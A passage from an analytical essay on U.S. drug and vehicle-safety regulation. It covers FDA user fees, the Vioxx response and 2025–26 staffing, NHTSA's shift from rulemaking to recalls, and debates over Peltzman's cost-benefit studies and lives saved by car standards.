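Delay was a problem for companies as well. In the late 1980s the FDA typically took more than two years to approve a new drug. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications, on condition that it spent the money on reviewers and aimed to meet agreed deadlines. By the end of the decade approval typically took about a year. The deadlines are targets, so if the FDA misses one, the drug still has to wait for approval, whereas under the 1938 law it could have gone on sale.

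An agency may go easy on the companies that pay it, and fees now supply about two-thirds of the FDA's budget for human drugs. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, which suggested that reviewers had hurried. FDA officials disputed the data, so the finding is tentative at best. But the fees also gave companies a direct interest in a well-staffed agency, because they were paying for prompt reviews.

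The fees also gave Congress a regular opportunity to change drug law, because the fee program expires every five years and neither companies nor legislators want it to lapse. When Congress renewed it in 1997, it said that one well-controlled trial plus confirming evidence could be enough to prove efficacy. The FDA had usually read the plural "investigations" in the 1962 law as requiring at least two. The change reduced the amount of evidence required, but companies still had to run a well-controlled trial.

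The 2007 renewal included the response to Vioxx, a painkiller that about 20 million Americans had taken. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among Vioxx users than among people taking an older drug. The FDA could not order a label change, so it negotiated with the manufacturer, Merck, for more than a year before a warning appeared in 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger.

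The National Academies called for stronger powers over drugs already on sale, noting that the patients in trials often differ from those who use the drug later. The 2007 law let the FDA require new studies after approval, order label changes and restrict how doctors prescribe a risky drug, much as it had done for thalidomide in 1998. It also required companies to publish the results of many trials. These powers strengthened the 1962 system where it was weakest, because the earlier law had focused on whether to let a drug onto the market. No bill was already pending when Vioxx was withdrawn, as one had been for thalidomide, but one was scheduled, and the law passed three years after the withdrawal.

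### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The current strain on the FDA comes mainly from inside the government. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was dismissing about 3,500 of the agency's employees, and many others left voluntarily. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies and that drug developers were finding it harder to deal with. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026, and in November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

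Makary had also changed review policy without new legislation. In June 2025 he announced vouchers that promised selected companies with drugs serving "national priorities" a decision in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. In February 2026 he and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's center for vaccines and other biologics, said that one main trial plus confirming evidence would become the agency's normal standard. The 1997 law already permitted this and still required a well-controlled study, but the FDA would no longer normally require a second trial, which could expose a fluke result in the first.

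In other cases companies complained that the agency had become stricter without warning. In November 2025 uniQure, which was developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, said the FDA had changed its mind about accepting a comparison with records of untreated patients. This kind of comparison had been one of the four accepted since 1970, but it is the weakest, and the FDA had good scientific reasons for caution. Still, a company can lose years if it plans a trial around one answer and the agency then gives another.

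Smothering, in Patashnik's sense, describes this period better than repeal does. The statute is intact, but the agency has fewer experienced people to apply it, and officials can choose which companies get the quickest reviews. That threatens the reputation Carpenter describes, which gives companies their reason to meet a demanding standard. In 2025 more than 200 biotechnology executives and investors warned the Senate in a letter that the staff cuts would slow new medicines.

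Congress has to renew the fee program by the end of September 2027. Democrats won control of both houses in November 2026, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from a society of regulatory professionals, predicts that the result will affect both oversight of the agency and the program's renewal. If the program lapsed, the FDA would lose the money that pays many of its remaining reviewers, but companies would still need its approval to sell anything new.

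## Why car-safety rulemaking gave way to recalls

On paper, the 1966 car-safety law has lasted about as well as the drug law. But within about ten years NHTSA, the agency that enforces it, had mostly stopped writing the demanding standards Congress wanted and was putting its effort into recalls.

### Automatic restraints and the test dummy

By 1976 NHTSA and its predecessors had issued about 50 standards, covering nearly every part of a car from the brakes to the fuel tank. Many of the early ones only wrote existing practice into law. For example, the rule on windshield washers required manufacturers to follow a recommended practice of the Society of Automotive Engineers (Coglianese, 2013, *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*).

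Standards that required new equipment were much harder to establish. The most important one addressed low seat belt use. As late as 1983, only about 14 percent of people wore seat belts. In the early 1970s NHTSA ordered manufacturers to install passive restraints, such as airbags or self-fastening belts, which protect people even if they do nothing. To test a design, a laboratory would crash a car with a dummy inside and measure the forces on the dummy.

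Chrysler and other manufacturers sued. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court rejected most of their arguments, including the claim that NHTSA could not require technology that was still in development. But it sent the rule back because the Act requires standards to be objective, and NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy in enough detail for different laboratories to get the same result. Coglianese notes that NHTSA reissued the rule with new specifications in about nine months.

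### The ignition interlock

The ruling left manufacturers another option, an ignition interlock that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Lee Iacocca of Ford had promoted the device, and NHTSA had objected that it was not passive. The agency still proposed it as an option in October 1971, after President Nixon met Ford officials and political pressure followed. Interlocks appeared in 1974 models.

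Drivers hated seat-belt interlocks. A bag of groceries on the front seat could stop a car from starting, and members of Congress received many complaints. Safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but in October 1974, about a year after cars with interlocks went on sale, Congress banned any requirement for them. It also banned any requirement for a seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, and gave itself a veto over later rules.

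### *State Farm* and the return of the airbag

The Carter administration ordered passive restraints again in 1977, starting with 1982 models. In October 1981, before the order took effect, the Reagan administration canceled it as part of a relief package for carmakers, who were losing money and jobs. NHTSA said that manufacturers planned to comply mainly with automatic belts that owners could detach, so it could not be sure the order would lead more people to wear belts.

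State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the cancellation. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered simply requiring airbags. Five justices also thought it had dismissed the automatic belts too easily. Under the decision, an agency must justify repealing a rule as carefully as adopting one. The decision did not protect proposals that NHTSA had never finished. Mashaw and Harfst point out that many of the Carter administration's projects were still pending when Reagan took office, so his appointees could drop them with little risk of losing in court.

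In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, reinstated the requirement but said she would cancel it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws by April 1989. Manufacturers lobbied for laws that would count toward the two-thirds, and safety groups lobbied for laws that would not. Many states passed belt laws as a result. Belt use doubled almost immediately and reached 88.5 percent in 2015.

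The escape clause never took effect. Ford chose to comply with airbags, newspapers reported on people who had walked away from serious crashes, and buyers began to want airbags. Congress required them in 1991, when manufacturers already planned to put them in 90 percent of passenger vehicles by the 1995 model year. All new cars had to have them from the 1998 model year, 25 years after the ruling on the dummy.

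### What made recalls easier

Mashaw and Harfst attribute the move to recalls mainly to the difference between what NHTSA had to prove in rulemaking cases and in recall cases. Manufacturers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had built a car to meet it, and judges then asked for evidence from real driving that the required equipment was practical. NHTSA seldom had any, because the point of the standard was to bring the equipment into use. The agency lost six of the ten such cases decided between 1968 and 1978, including one over a braking standard meant to bring antilock brakes to heavy trucks.

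Recall cases required much less evidence than rulemaking, since repeated failures of a safety-related part were enough. In a 1975 case over General Motors wheels, a court held that a part could count as defective even if it failed because owners had overloaded their vehicles, as long as the company could have foreseen the overloading.

Congress and the White House encouraged the shift. From the mid-1970s the president's staff examined the costs and benefits of proposed standards, but not of recalls. The 1974 law that banned the interlock also required manufacturers to repair defects for free, doubled the fines for hiding them and gave NHTSA the power to issue subpoenas. NHTSA's engineers lost influence to lawyers and economists, who added stages of internal review to protect future standards from legal challenge.

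Recalls were easier to win than new standards, and they reach cars that people already own, whereas a standard can take decades to spread through all the cars on the road. But a recall can only correct a fault. In the 1980s NHTSA tried to make General Motors recall its X-cars because their rear wheels seemed to lock too early in braking. A court ruled against NHTSA in 1988 because the agency had identified no broken part and the cars were no worse than their competitors. If all manufacturers' brakes were inadequate, NHTSA needed a new standard to improve them.

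Vehicle faults also cause few crashes. In a government survey published in 2008, investigators blamed the condition of the vehicle in 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4 percent, and some of those involved poor maintenance. McDonald (2009) argues from similar evidence in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* that policy should focus more on drivers. The survey's finding does not weaken the case for standards, because airbags and stronger doors also protect people in crashes caused by a driver's mistake.

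### Did the courts cause the change?

Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee that scholars had exaggerated the effect of the court decisions on rulemaking. NHTSA issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the years before the *Chrysler* decision. New proposals fell sharply only after Congress voted against the interlock in October 1974. Final rules then dropped to an average of 19 a year between 1977 and 1986. Coglianese found other explanations for the decline more plausible: NHTSA had already regulated most parts of the car, the public had lost enthusiasm and the agency's budget had shrunk since 1972.

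Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules is a poor measure of their importance. NHTSA itself reported that no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986. Coglianese cites the small number of later lawsuits as evidence that courts posed little threat, but there may have been few only because the rules had become too weak to be worth fighting. Between 1986 and 2015, no major carmaker took NHTSA to court over a safety rule.

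Coglianese and Mashaw and Harfst also disagree about recalls. Coglianese objected that the early totals included recalls that companies had started, and that the recalls NHTSA initiated had grown along with the number of vehicles on the road. In Mashaw and Harfst's later figures, the average number of vehicles recalled each year after a NHTSA investigation rose from 3.9 million in 1966–1985 to 8.2 million in 1986–2015. Over this longer period, these recalls grew faster than the number of registered vehicles, which increased by 64 percent.

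Coglianese is probably right about the timing, because the interlock vote fits the fall in proposals better than the *Chrysler* ruling does. But the ruling may have contributed to that vote, since according to Mashaw and Harfst it led manufacturers to use interlocks.

Politics then kept rulemaking slow for another decade. Reagan's appointees usually asked for more research instead of rejecting proposals outright. An engineer recalled that Raymond Peck, Reagan's first head of NHTSA, kept returning a plan for a one-dollar hook in the back seat and asking for one that cost 97 cents. Nearly a third of the agency's professional staff left. John Dingell of Michigan, whose district included Ford's headquarters, chaired the House committee responsible for NHTSA from 1981 to 1995. Three bills ordering new standards passed the Senate without opposition but died in the House.

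### Firestone and the 2000 law

The recall system failed in the next disaster, when treads peeled off Firestone tires at high speed, mostly on Ford Explorers, which could then roll over. In 1998, a researcher at State Farm told NHTSA about 21 such cases, but the agency did not open an investigation until May 2000, after a Houston television station had reported on the crashes. That August, Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires. NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths in the United States. Ford had started replacing the tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but the law did not require it to tell American officials.

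Congress passed the TREAD Act in October, two months after the recall, without a recorded vote against it. The bill was new, unlike Kefauver's in 1962, but Ford and Firestone were blaming each other in public and neither could effectively oppose it. The Act required manufacturers to tell NHTSA about their safety campaigns in foreign countries. It also created an early-warning system, under which they regularly report deaths, injuries, property damage, complaints and warranty claims that might reveal a defect.

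The sections on standards were less ambitious. One called for updating the passenger-car tire standard, which was more than 30 years old and predated the general use of radial tires. NHTSA had given up enforcing it, and the industry itself wanted a new one. Another section moved the identification number to the outside of the tire, where owners could check it during a recall. The only fairly new requirement was a warning light for underinflated tires. NHTSA at first let manufacturers choose a cheaper system that missed many underinflated tires, until a consumer group sued and won in 2003.

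The early-warning reports did not prevent the next scandal. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because the ignition could slip out of position while someone was driving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. Company engineers had known of the problem for more than a decade, and NHTSA had twice decided against a formal investigation. An official audit in 2015 criticized how the agency analyzed its data. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Defective*, an article on a similar dispute over Toyota cars, points out that relying on recalls usually means people get hurt before anyone fixes the fault.

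### Orders from Congress and voluntary agreements

Between 1991 and 2012 Congress passed eight laws directing NHTSA to work on particular standards, usually by a deadline. The laws did not change the legal tests that had caused the agency trouble in court. NHTSA responded by choosing equipment that manufacturers were already adopting. It expected, for example, that 73 percent of new vehicles would have backup cameras by 2018 even without the rule requiring them.

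Congress sometimes told NHTSA to address problems that hardly existed. A 2007 law required the agency to consider requiring power windows to reverse when they hit an obstruction. NHTSA proposed to require this feature only on windows that close at a single touch. All of those windows already had it, so the agency estimated both the costs and the benefits at zero. It withdrew the proposal in 2011.

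Later laws produced a backlog. According to NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rulemakings that Congress ordered in 2012, 2015 and 2021. The agency credited extra money from the 2021 law with helping it finish 37 final rules in three years. The Government Accountability Office blamed some of the delay on poor scheduling of early work such as research contracts. In a letter to the agency, Senator Markey's office (2025) listed overdue rules, including one requiring cars with keyless ignitions to shut off after idling for a set time.

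Voluntary agreements were supposed to be faster than rulemaking. In 2015 ten manufacturers promised NHTSA and an insurers' research group that by 2022 they would make automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when a crash is imminent, standard on new cars. Other companies joined later. The agreement needed no cost-benefit review and there was no rule for anyone to challenge, but NHTSA could not enforce it. The braking systems did spread to nearly all new cars.

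In the 2021 law, Congress asked for a binding standard as well. NHTSA issued one in 2024 that requires cars to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a range of tests, some of them in the dark, and to start braking at speeds of up to 90 miles an hour. The agency had rarely attempted such a demanding standard since the 1970s, and the manufacturers' trade association challenged it in court in January 2025.

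### NHTSA in 2026

*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, an NHTSA press release of November 24, 2026, announced a plan to delay that standard from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers. The title is premature, because the agency must consider public comments before it can adopt the change. NHTSA's tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems often failed at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the plan "an unnecessary delay", as Perez reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). The group found it odd that the same department was hurrying to put driverless cars on the road, since they also rely on automatic braking. The test results are a reasonable ground for more time, but they also show that manufacturers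 had not gone much beyond the voluntary agreement on their own.

NHTSA has fewer people to write or defend standards. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) reports that the agency had 554 employees in January 2026, down from 790 in 2024. The Trump administration had asked for 6.8 percent less money for 2026 than the year before, and Congress provided $23 million less than the administration requested.

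Much of NHTSA's recent rulemaking has relaxed or removed requirements. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, counts 14 rules in June that deleted obsolete text. These deletions did little to reduce protection, because newer standards had already replaced the old ones. In April the agency postponed new seat-belt reminders to September 2028, after manufacturers complained that they had too little time.

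Driverless cars have made the agency depend even more on finding defects. No federal standard sets how well the software must drive. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to allow driverless cars without a brake pedal, as long as they stop within the usual distance. The proposal did not cover whether the software brakes at the right moment. A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require standards for automated driving, but Congress had already failed for years to agree on such a law, as Canis noted in *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2021).

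For now NHTSA depends on the reports it has required companies to file since 2021 on crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, recalled the software in 950 cars and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. The Trump administration eased the reporting requirements in 2025, though Covington describes the changes as modest. In May 2026 NHTSA used the reports to open an investigation of Avride, whose cars had crashed in Texas when they changed lanes or failed to respond to other vehicles.

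Recalls work better for software than they did for tires. Owners of about a quarter of recalled vehicles never get the repair, but a company can update its whole driverless fleet at once. A software recall still usually starts after a crash, though.

### Drugs, cars and food compared

Four differences between drug and car regulation might explain why drug approval stayed demanding while strict new car standards became rare.

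| | Drugs | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | The company must prove that its drug is safe and effective | NHTSA must justify each standard, and manufacturers certify their own cars | The government must show that meat is adulterated, and other factories write their own safety plans |
| Does sale wait for officials? | Yes, for every new drug | No, except for cars that need an exemption | Yes for meat, no for most other food |
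| Do consumers notice the rules? | Seldom, unless they are waiting for a drug | Yes, when a rule changes how they drive | Seldom |
| Which companies gain? | Research and generic companies whose products have approval | Equipment suppliers and, through fewer claims, insurers | Large meat companies and brands that depend on public trust |

The most important difference is probably whether a product needs approval before it can be sold, because that determines who loses when an agency is slow. Companies cannot sell new drugs until the FDA approves them, so they have a reason to pay for its reviewers. When NHTSA is slow to write a standard, manufacturers keep selling their existing cars, and the people who might have benefited from the standard do not know that it would have helped them.

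Some driverless cars now provide a partial test of this explanation. Zoox, which builds cars without manual controls, cannot charge for rides until NHTSA exempts it from parts of eight standards. It applied in September 2025 and was still waiting in June 2026. A bill in Congress would give NHTSA one year to decide such requests. As with drugs, the companies want the agency to work faster.

Consumers' experience explains the interlock's failure better than it explains the overall decline in rulemaking. The device annoyed people every time they started the car, whereas airbags required no effort and became popular. Drug approval mostly frustrates patients who have run out of treatments, and accelerated approval shortened their wait. Regulators can't make a similar exception when a car rule irritates millions of drivers.

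Carmakers also gain less from regulation than drugmakers do. FDA approval protects drugmakers from untested competitors, but a safety standard gives a carmaker no advantage because every competitor has to meet it. The insurers who gained from airbags helped save the rule in 1983, but they had less influence in Congress than the carmakers.

Food inspection falls between the two and helps separate the explanations. Meat companies cannot sell without federal inspectors, so they have a strong incentive to keep the inspection service funded. But they had no duty to prove their meat free of salmonella, and after *Supreme Beef*, the government could not close a plant just for failing salmonella tests. Requiring inspection before sale kept inspectors in the plants but did not keep the new salmonella limits enforceable. Most other food has neither protection, so a factory can keep selling when the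 FDA misses its inspection target.

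## What the reforms saved and what they cost

Critics of these laws argue that legislators overreact to disasters. They say a few shocking deaths make a rare danger look common, Congress votes in a hurry, and the public lives with the consequences for decades. *History of Federal Regulation*, a libertarian account of American drug law, traces the pattern back to 1902, when Congress required federal approval of vaccines and similar products after contaminated batches had killed several children. Its most important example is the 1962 drug law. It argues that thalidomide gave Congress no reason to require proof that drugs work, because the 1938 Act already made companies show that new drugs were safe.

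### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how a whole society can come to misjudge a danger. People estimate how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who has read about a poisoning every day for a week will overrate the chance of being poisoned.

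Most of us know little about most risks, so we take our beliefs from those who seem to know more, and each person who does so makes the belief look better supported. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger keep quiet or pretend to agree to avoid seeming callous. The two cascades reinforce each other, usually after a striking event, and together they form an availability cascade.

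Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who deliberately try to start a public alarm. The term fits Henry Wallace, who distributed a dead girl's photograph in 1937, and Kefauver's staff, who tipped off the *Washington Post* in 1962. Companies do this too, for example by publicizing a few enormous damage awards to win limits on lawsuits. Among the costly mistakes, Kuran and Sunstein list the alarm over Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, and the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. They proposed better protecting civil servants from sudden public demands, having scientists review proposed rules, and creating a public database of risks.

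They also said that cascades often do good by ending public indifference to long-neglected problems. Even if a cascade helped to pass a law, whether the law was a mistake depends on what it saved and what it cost.

### Peltzman's case against the 1962 law

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first major attempt to measure the drug law's benefits and costs. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs made from a single compound that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

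To estimate how much of the drop was due to the law, Peltzman modeled the number of new drugs as a delayed response to demand for medicines, which he measured by such things as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterward without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

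Peltzman then estimated what consumers had gained and lost. He reasoned that if doctors had been misled into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs would have fallen as doctors learned better. He compared demand for new drugs shortly after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that doctors had been wasting little money. According to Seidman's summary in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million a year because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition. The net loss was $250 million to $350 million a year. Peltzman thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a greater risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress.

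Peltzman's weakest assumption is that doctors learn which drugs are useless. Seidman, a political scientist, pointed out that doctors learn little from experience without running large controlled trials, because many patients recover whatever they take. The National Academy of Sciences panels and the FDA later found about three in ten of the older products they reviewed to be ineffective, although some had been on sale for decades. The experts whose ratings Peltzman used judged fewer than one in ten new drugs ineffective. The two figures cover different products, since the review included many combinations of existing drugs and Peltzman looked at new compounds, but the difference suggests that he undervalued the efficacy requirement.

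### How much of the decline did the law cause?

FDA officials replied to Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962, that the number of important new drugs had stayed level for 22 years, and that Americans lacked no valuable medicine available elsewhere. Peltzman had tried to allow for the earlier decline, but with his method, any other change at about the same time would still look like an effect of the law. Companies might have used up the easier discoveries, thalidomide might have made them and their customers more cautious, and advances in toxicology might have led them to run more tests even without the law.

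The claim about important drugs was hard to check because experts did not agree on which drugs were important. Peltzman found a statistically significant decline in an unpublished version of the FDA's own list. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas looked at sales instead in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 made up 20 percent of prescription-drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 made up 5.5 percent at the end of theirs. The share would have fallen less if companies had stopped introducing only drugs that few people wanted. Sales are a poor guide to medical value, but this is still evidence that the decline was real.

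The strongest reply was that other countries had seen fewer new drugs too. Grabowski and colleagues tested this by comparing the United States with Britain. British companies worked with the same science and had been more directly affected by thalidomide, but until 1971 Britain had only a voluntary safety committee and no efficacy requirement. For each country, they calculated how many new drugs its companies discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the figure fell to about a third in Britain and about a sixth in the United States.

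If American drug output per research dollar would have fallen at the British rate without the 1962 law, the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase. British figures for the early 1970s support this estimate. After Britain began compulsory licensing in 1971, its output per research dollar fell by more than half, while the American figure fell by about a quarter.

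The estimate could be too high or too low. Grabowski and colleagues had only two years of British data from before 1962, and they counted any other change peculiar to the United States as an effect of regulation. But British companies also sold drugs in America and had to meet its rules, so the law probably caused some of the British decline too, which the estimate leaves out. I think these studies support, at most, blaming the law for a large part of the drop, whereas Peltzman blamed it for all of it.

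The length of drug applications gives an idea of the burden. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anesthetic in 1968.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, argued that Americans were missing particular drugs. He compared the medicines introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found the United States well behind. British doctors considered many of the missing drugs important, and most American doctors had not heard of them. The gap was widest for heart disease. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drug from 1968 to 1972, partly because one suspicious official could block them. In 1974 the head of its drug bureau withdrew the claim that Americans lacked nothing, and Wardell told the Senate that the agency had improved markedly. He favored releasing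 drugs earlier to selected doctors, with close monitoring, and never wanted to repeal the law.

Later changes suggest that much of the delay came from how the FDA applied the law. Approvals became much faster in the 1990s, once company fees paid for more reviewers, although companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan found that when Congress renewed the fees for generic drugs in 2017 and manufacturers faced lower barriers, more companies entered the market and prices dropped. He also estimated that the rapid approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. These cases show that delay can do great harm. But the vaccines still went through large controlled trials before approval, so their success is not a reason to stop requiring proof.

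The charge of overreaction is therefore half right for drugs. The 1938 law added a modest check that any competent company could pass. The 1962 law imposed large costs that Congress had not weighed, and for its first decade or more the FDA applied it too slowly. Peltzman's finding that the 1962 law caused a net loss is much less secure, because it depends on his low estimate of the benefits. An economist advising a federal review panel in the 1970s concluded that nobody could firmly judge the law's overall effect on consumers, and later studies have not produced a reliable estimate of it either.

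### Approving a bad drug and delaying a good one

A regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a useful one, and both mistakes kill people. Suppose ten new heart drugs look equally promising after early trials. Nine of them work. Each of the nine would go to 100,000 patients, of whom 5,000 would die within a year without the drug and 4,000 with it. The tenth has a hidden defect and would kill 3,000 people before doctors noticed. Another year of trials would reveal which drug is defective.

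If the regulator approves all ten drugs now, the nine good ones save 9,000 lives in the first year and the bad one kills 3,000 people. Waiting a year prevents those 3,000 deaths, but the other 9,000 people die, a net loss of 6,000 lives. But if three of the ten drugs were dangerous, waiting would prevent 9,000 deaths and allow 7,000, so the extra year would be worth it.

The public would see only one of these losses. The 3,000 would all have taken the same product, so their families could blame it, sue its maker and testify before Congress. The 9,000 would die of heart disease, as such patients always had. Without the drug, 5,000 in each group of 100,000 would die instead of 4,000, and not even their doctors could tell which 1,000 it would have saved.

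Officials respond to the deaths people can see. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said his staff could not find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking approvals were too frequent to count. The choice to approve a drug could be hard. Wardell's side cited practolol, a heart drug, as one Americans were missing. It suited some patients with asthma who could not take the available alternative, but it turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

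This pattern has exceptions. AIDS patients knew which drugs they were waiting for, so they could protest the delay. A harmful drug can also escape notice if it causes a common illness, as Vioxx did when it caused heart attacks. Thalidomide's victims were easy to identify because their injuries were otherwise so rare.

Seidman saw that the same bias can lead to too little protection. Governments spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but little per life saved on making mines safer. Before 1966, people who died on the roads were overlooked in the same way as the 9,000 heart patients.

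### Did safer cars make drivers reckless?

By 1975, federal rules for cars required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that these features made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. As in his drug study, he compared the record with a projection of what would have happened without regulation. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate the benefit, and the assistant could not find one. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman thought a rise in deaths among people outside the car had offset the lives saved inside it.

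Economists repeatedly tested the idea that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the protection from the equipment appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) reran Peltzman's model on better data and found little or no such effect. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) reported that most tests had found some offsetting behavior, but that the tests had used national or state totals, which cannot show how individual drivers reacted.

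The clearest support comes from racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Commuters should react much less, because turning extra safety into speed saves them a few minutes, whereas it wins racing drivers prizes.

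Peltzman may also have looked too early. His data ended in 1972, when about half the cars on the road predated the standards and few people wore their belts. The government now estimates that safety technology saved 2,225 people that year, when about 55,000 died in crashes. A model of national totals could easily miss a difference of 4 percent.

### Lives saved by car standards

Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* describes how NHTSA estimates the effect of each feature by comparing vehicles built just before and just after manufacturers introduced it, rather than by using national totals. The agency then uses these estimates and its records of fatal crashes to calculate how many more people would have died without the equipment.

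Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimated that safety improvements to vehicles saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. They credited 552,174 of these, or 64 percent, to the federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers had adopted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release about the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credits the standards with all 860,000.

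Even the smaller number depends on a rule of thumb. For each standard, Simons and colleagues took the share of new vehicles that already had the equipment just before NHTSA proposed the rule, and counted only that share as voluntary in every later year. This probably gives the standards too much credit, because manufacturers would have kept adding popular features. NHTSA expected most new vehicles to have backup cameras without a rule. The method may also give the standards too little credit, because it counts equipment that companies added in 1966 and 1967 as voluntary, although Congress was then writing or had just passed the law.

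Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports that an earlier NHTSA study credited seat belts with more than 330,000 of the 613,501 lives saved by vehicle safety technology through 2012. The federal standard put belts in cars, but state laws got many people to wear them. The yearly total of lives saved rose from 4,275 in 1983 to 11,331 in 1988 as states passed these laws.

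The standards explain only part of the long fall in the death rate. Tedlow and Hundt give 8.8 deaths per 100 million miles in 1947, 5.5 in 1965 and 2.7 in 1983. In 2019 the rate was about 1.1, based on roughly 3.3 trillion miles driven and the approximately 36,500 deaths reported in NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019*. Simons and colleagues credit the standards with saving 27,723 lives that year. Had those people died, the rate would have been just under 2, so by this estimate the standards account for about a fifth of the fall since 1965.

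The standards' share of the fall in the death rate is larger if the calculation starts from 1965, when roads were more dangerous and the same equipment would have saved more people per mile. The standards prevented about 36 percent of the deaths that would have occurred in 2019 without this equipment. Cutting the 1965 rate by that proportion would account for nearly half of the fall. A third is a reasonable middle estimate. Better roads, less drunk driving, faster emergency care and an older population of drivers probably explain much of the rest.

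By 2019, the safety equipment added since 1965 cost about $2,400 on the average new passenger car and weighed 239 pounds. The equipment credited to the standards cost $586 billion over 52 years in 2019 prices, including extra fuel. That is about $1.1 million for each life saved, without counting the injuries prevented. It is far below the $11.3 million at which the government values preventing a death, and also below the $1.6 million that a death costs in lost earnings, household work and other direct costs. If the standards deserved credit for only half as many lives, the cost per life would still be far below the first figure, but not below the second.

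Some car safety equipment did less than its supporters had hoped. The Regulatory Review notes that antilock brakes were not among the 31 technologies that NHTSA found had reduced deaths. Even so, the car reforms were not an overreaction. The scandal over GM's detectives was an unusual reason to pass a law, but the danger the law addressed was killing about 49,000 people a year.

### Food

Nobody has made a comparable calculation for the food laws, so we can only judge whether each response was in proportion to the danger. The 1906 meat law comes closest to a cascade, since it passed more because of disgust than because of deaths, but its cost was limited because it extended an existing inspection system.

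The hamburger deaths of 1993 drew attention to a much larger danger that officials had known about for years. The Department of Agriculture then banned one strain of bacteria in ground beef but continued to allow salmonella on raw chicken, so its response is hard to call overcautious.

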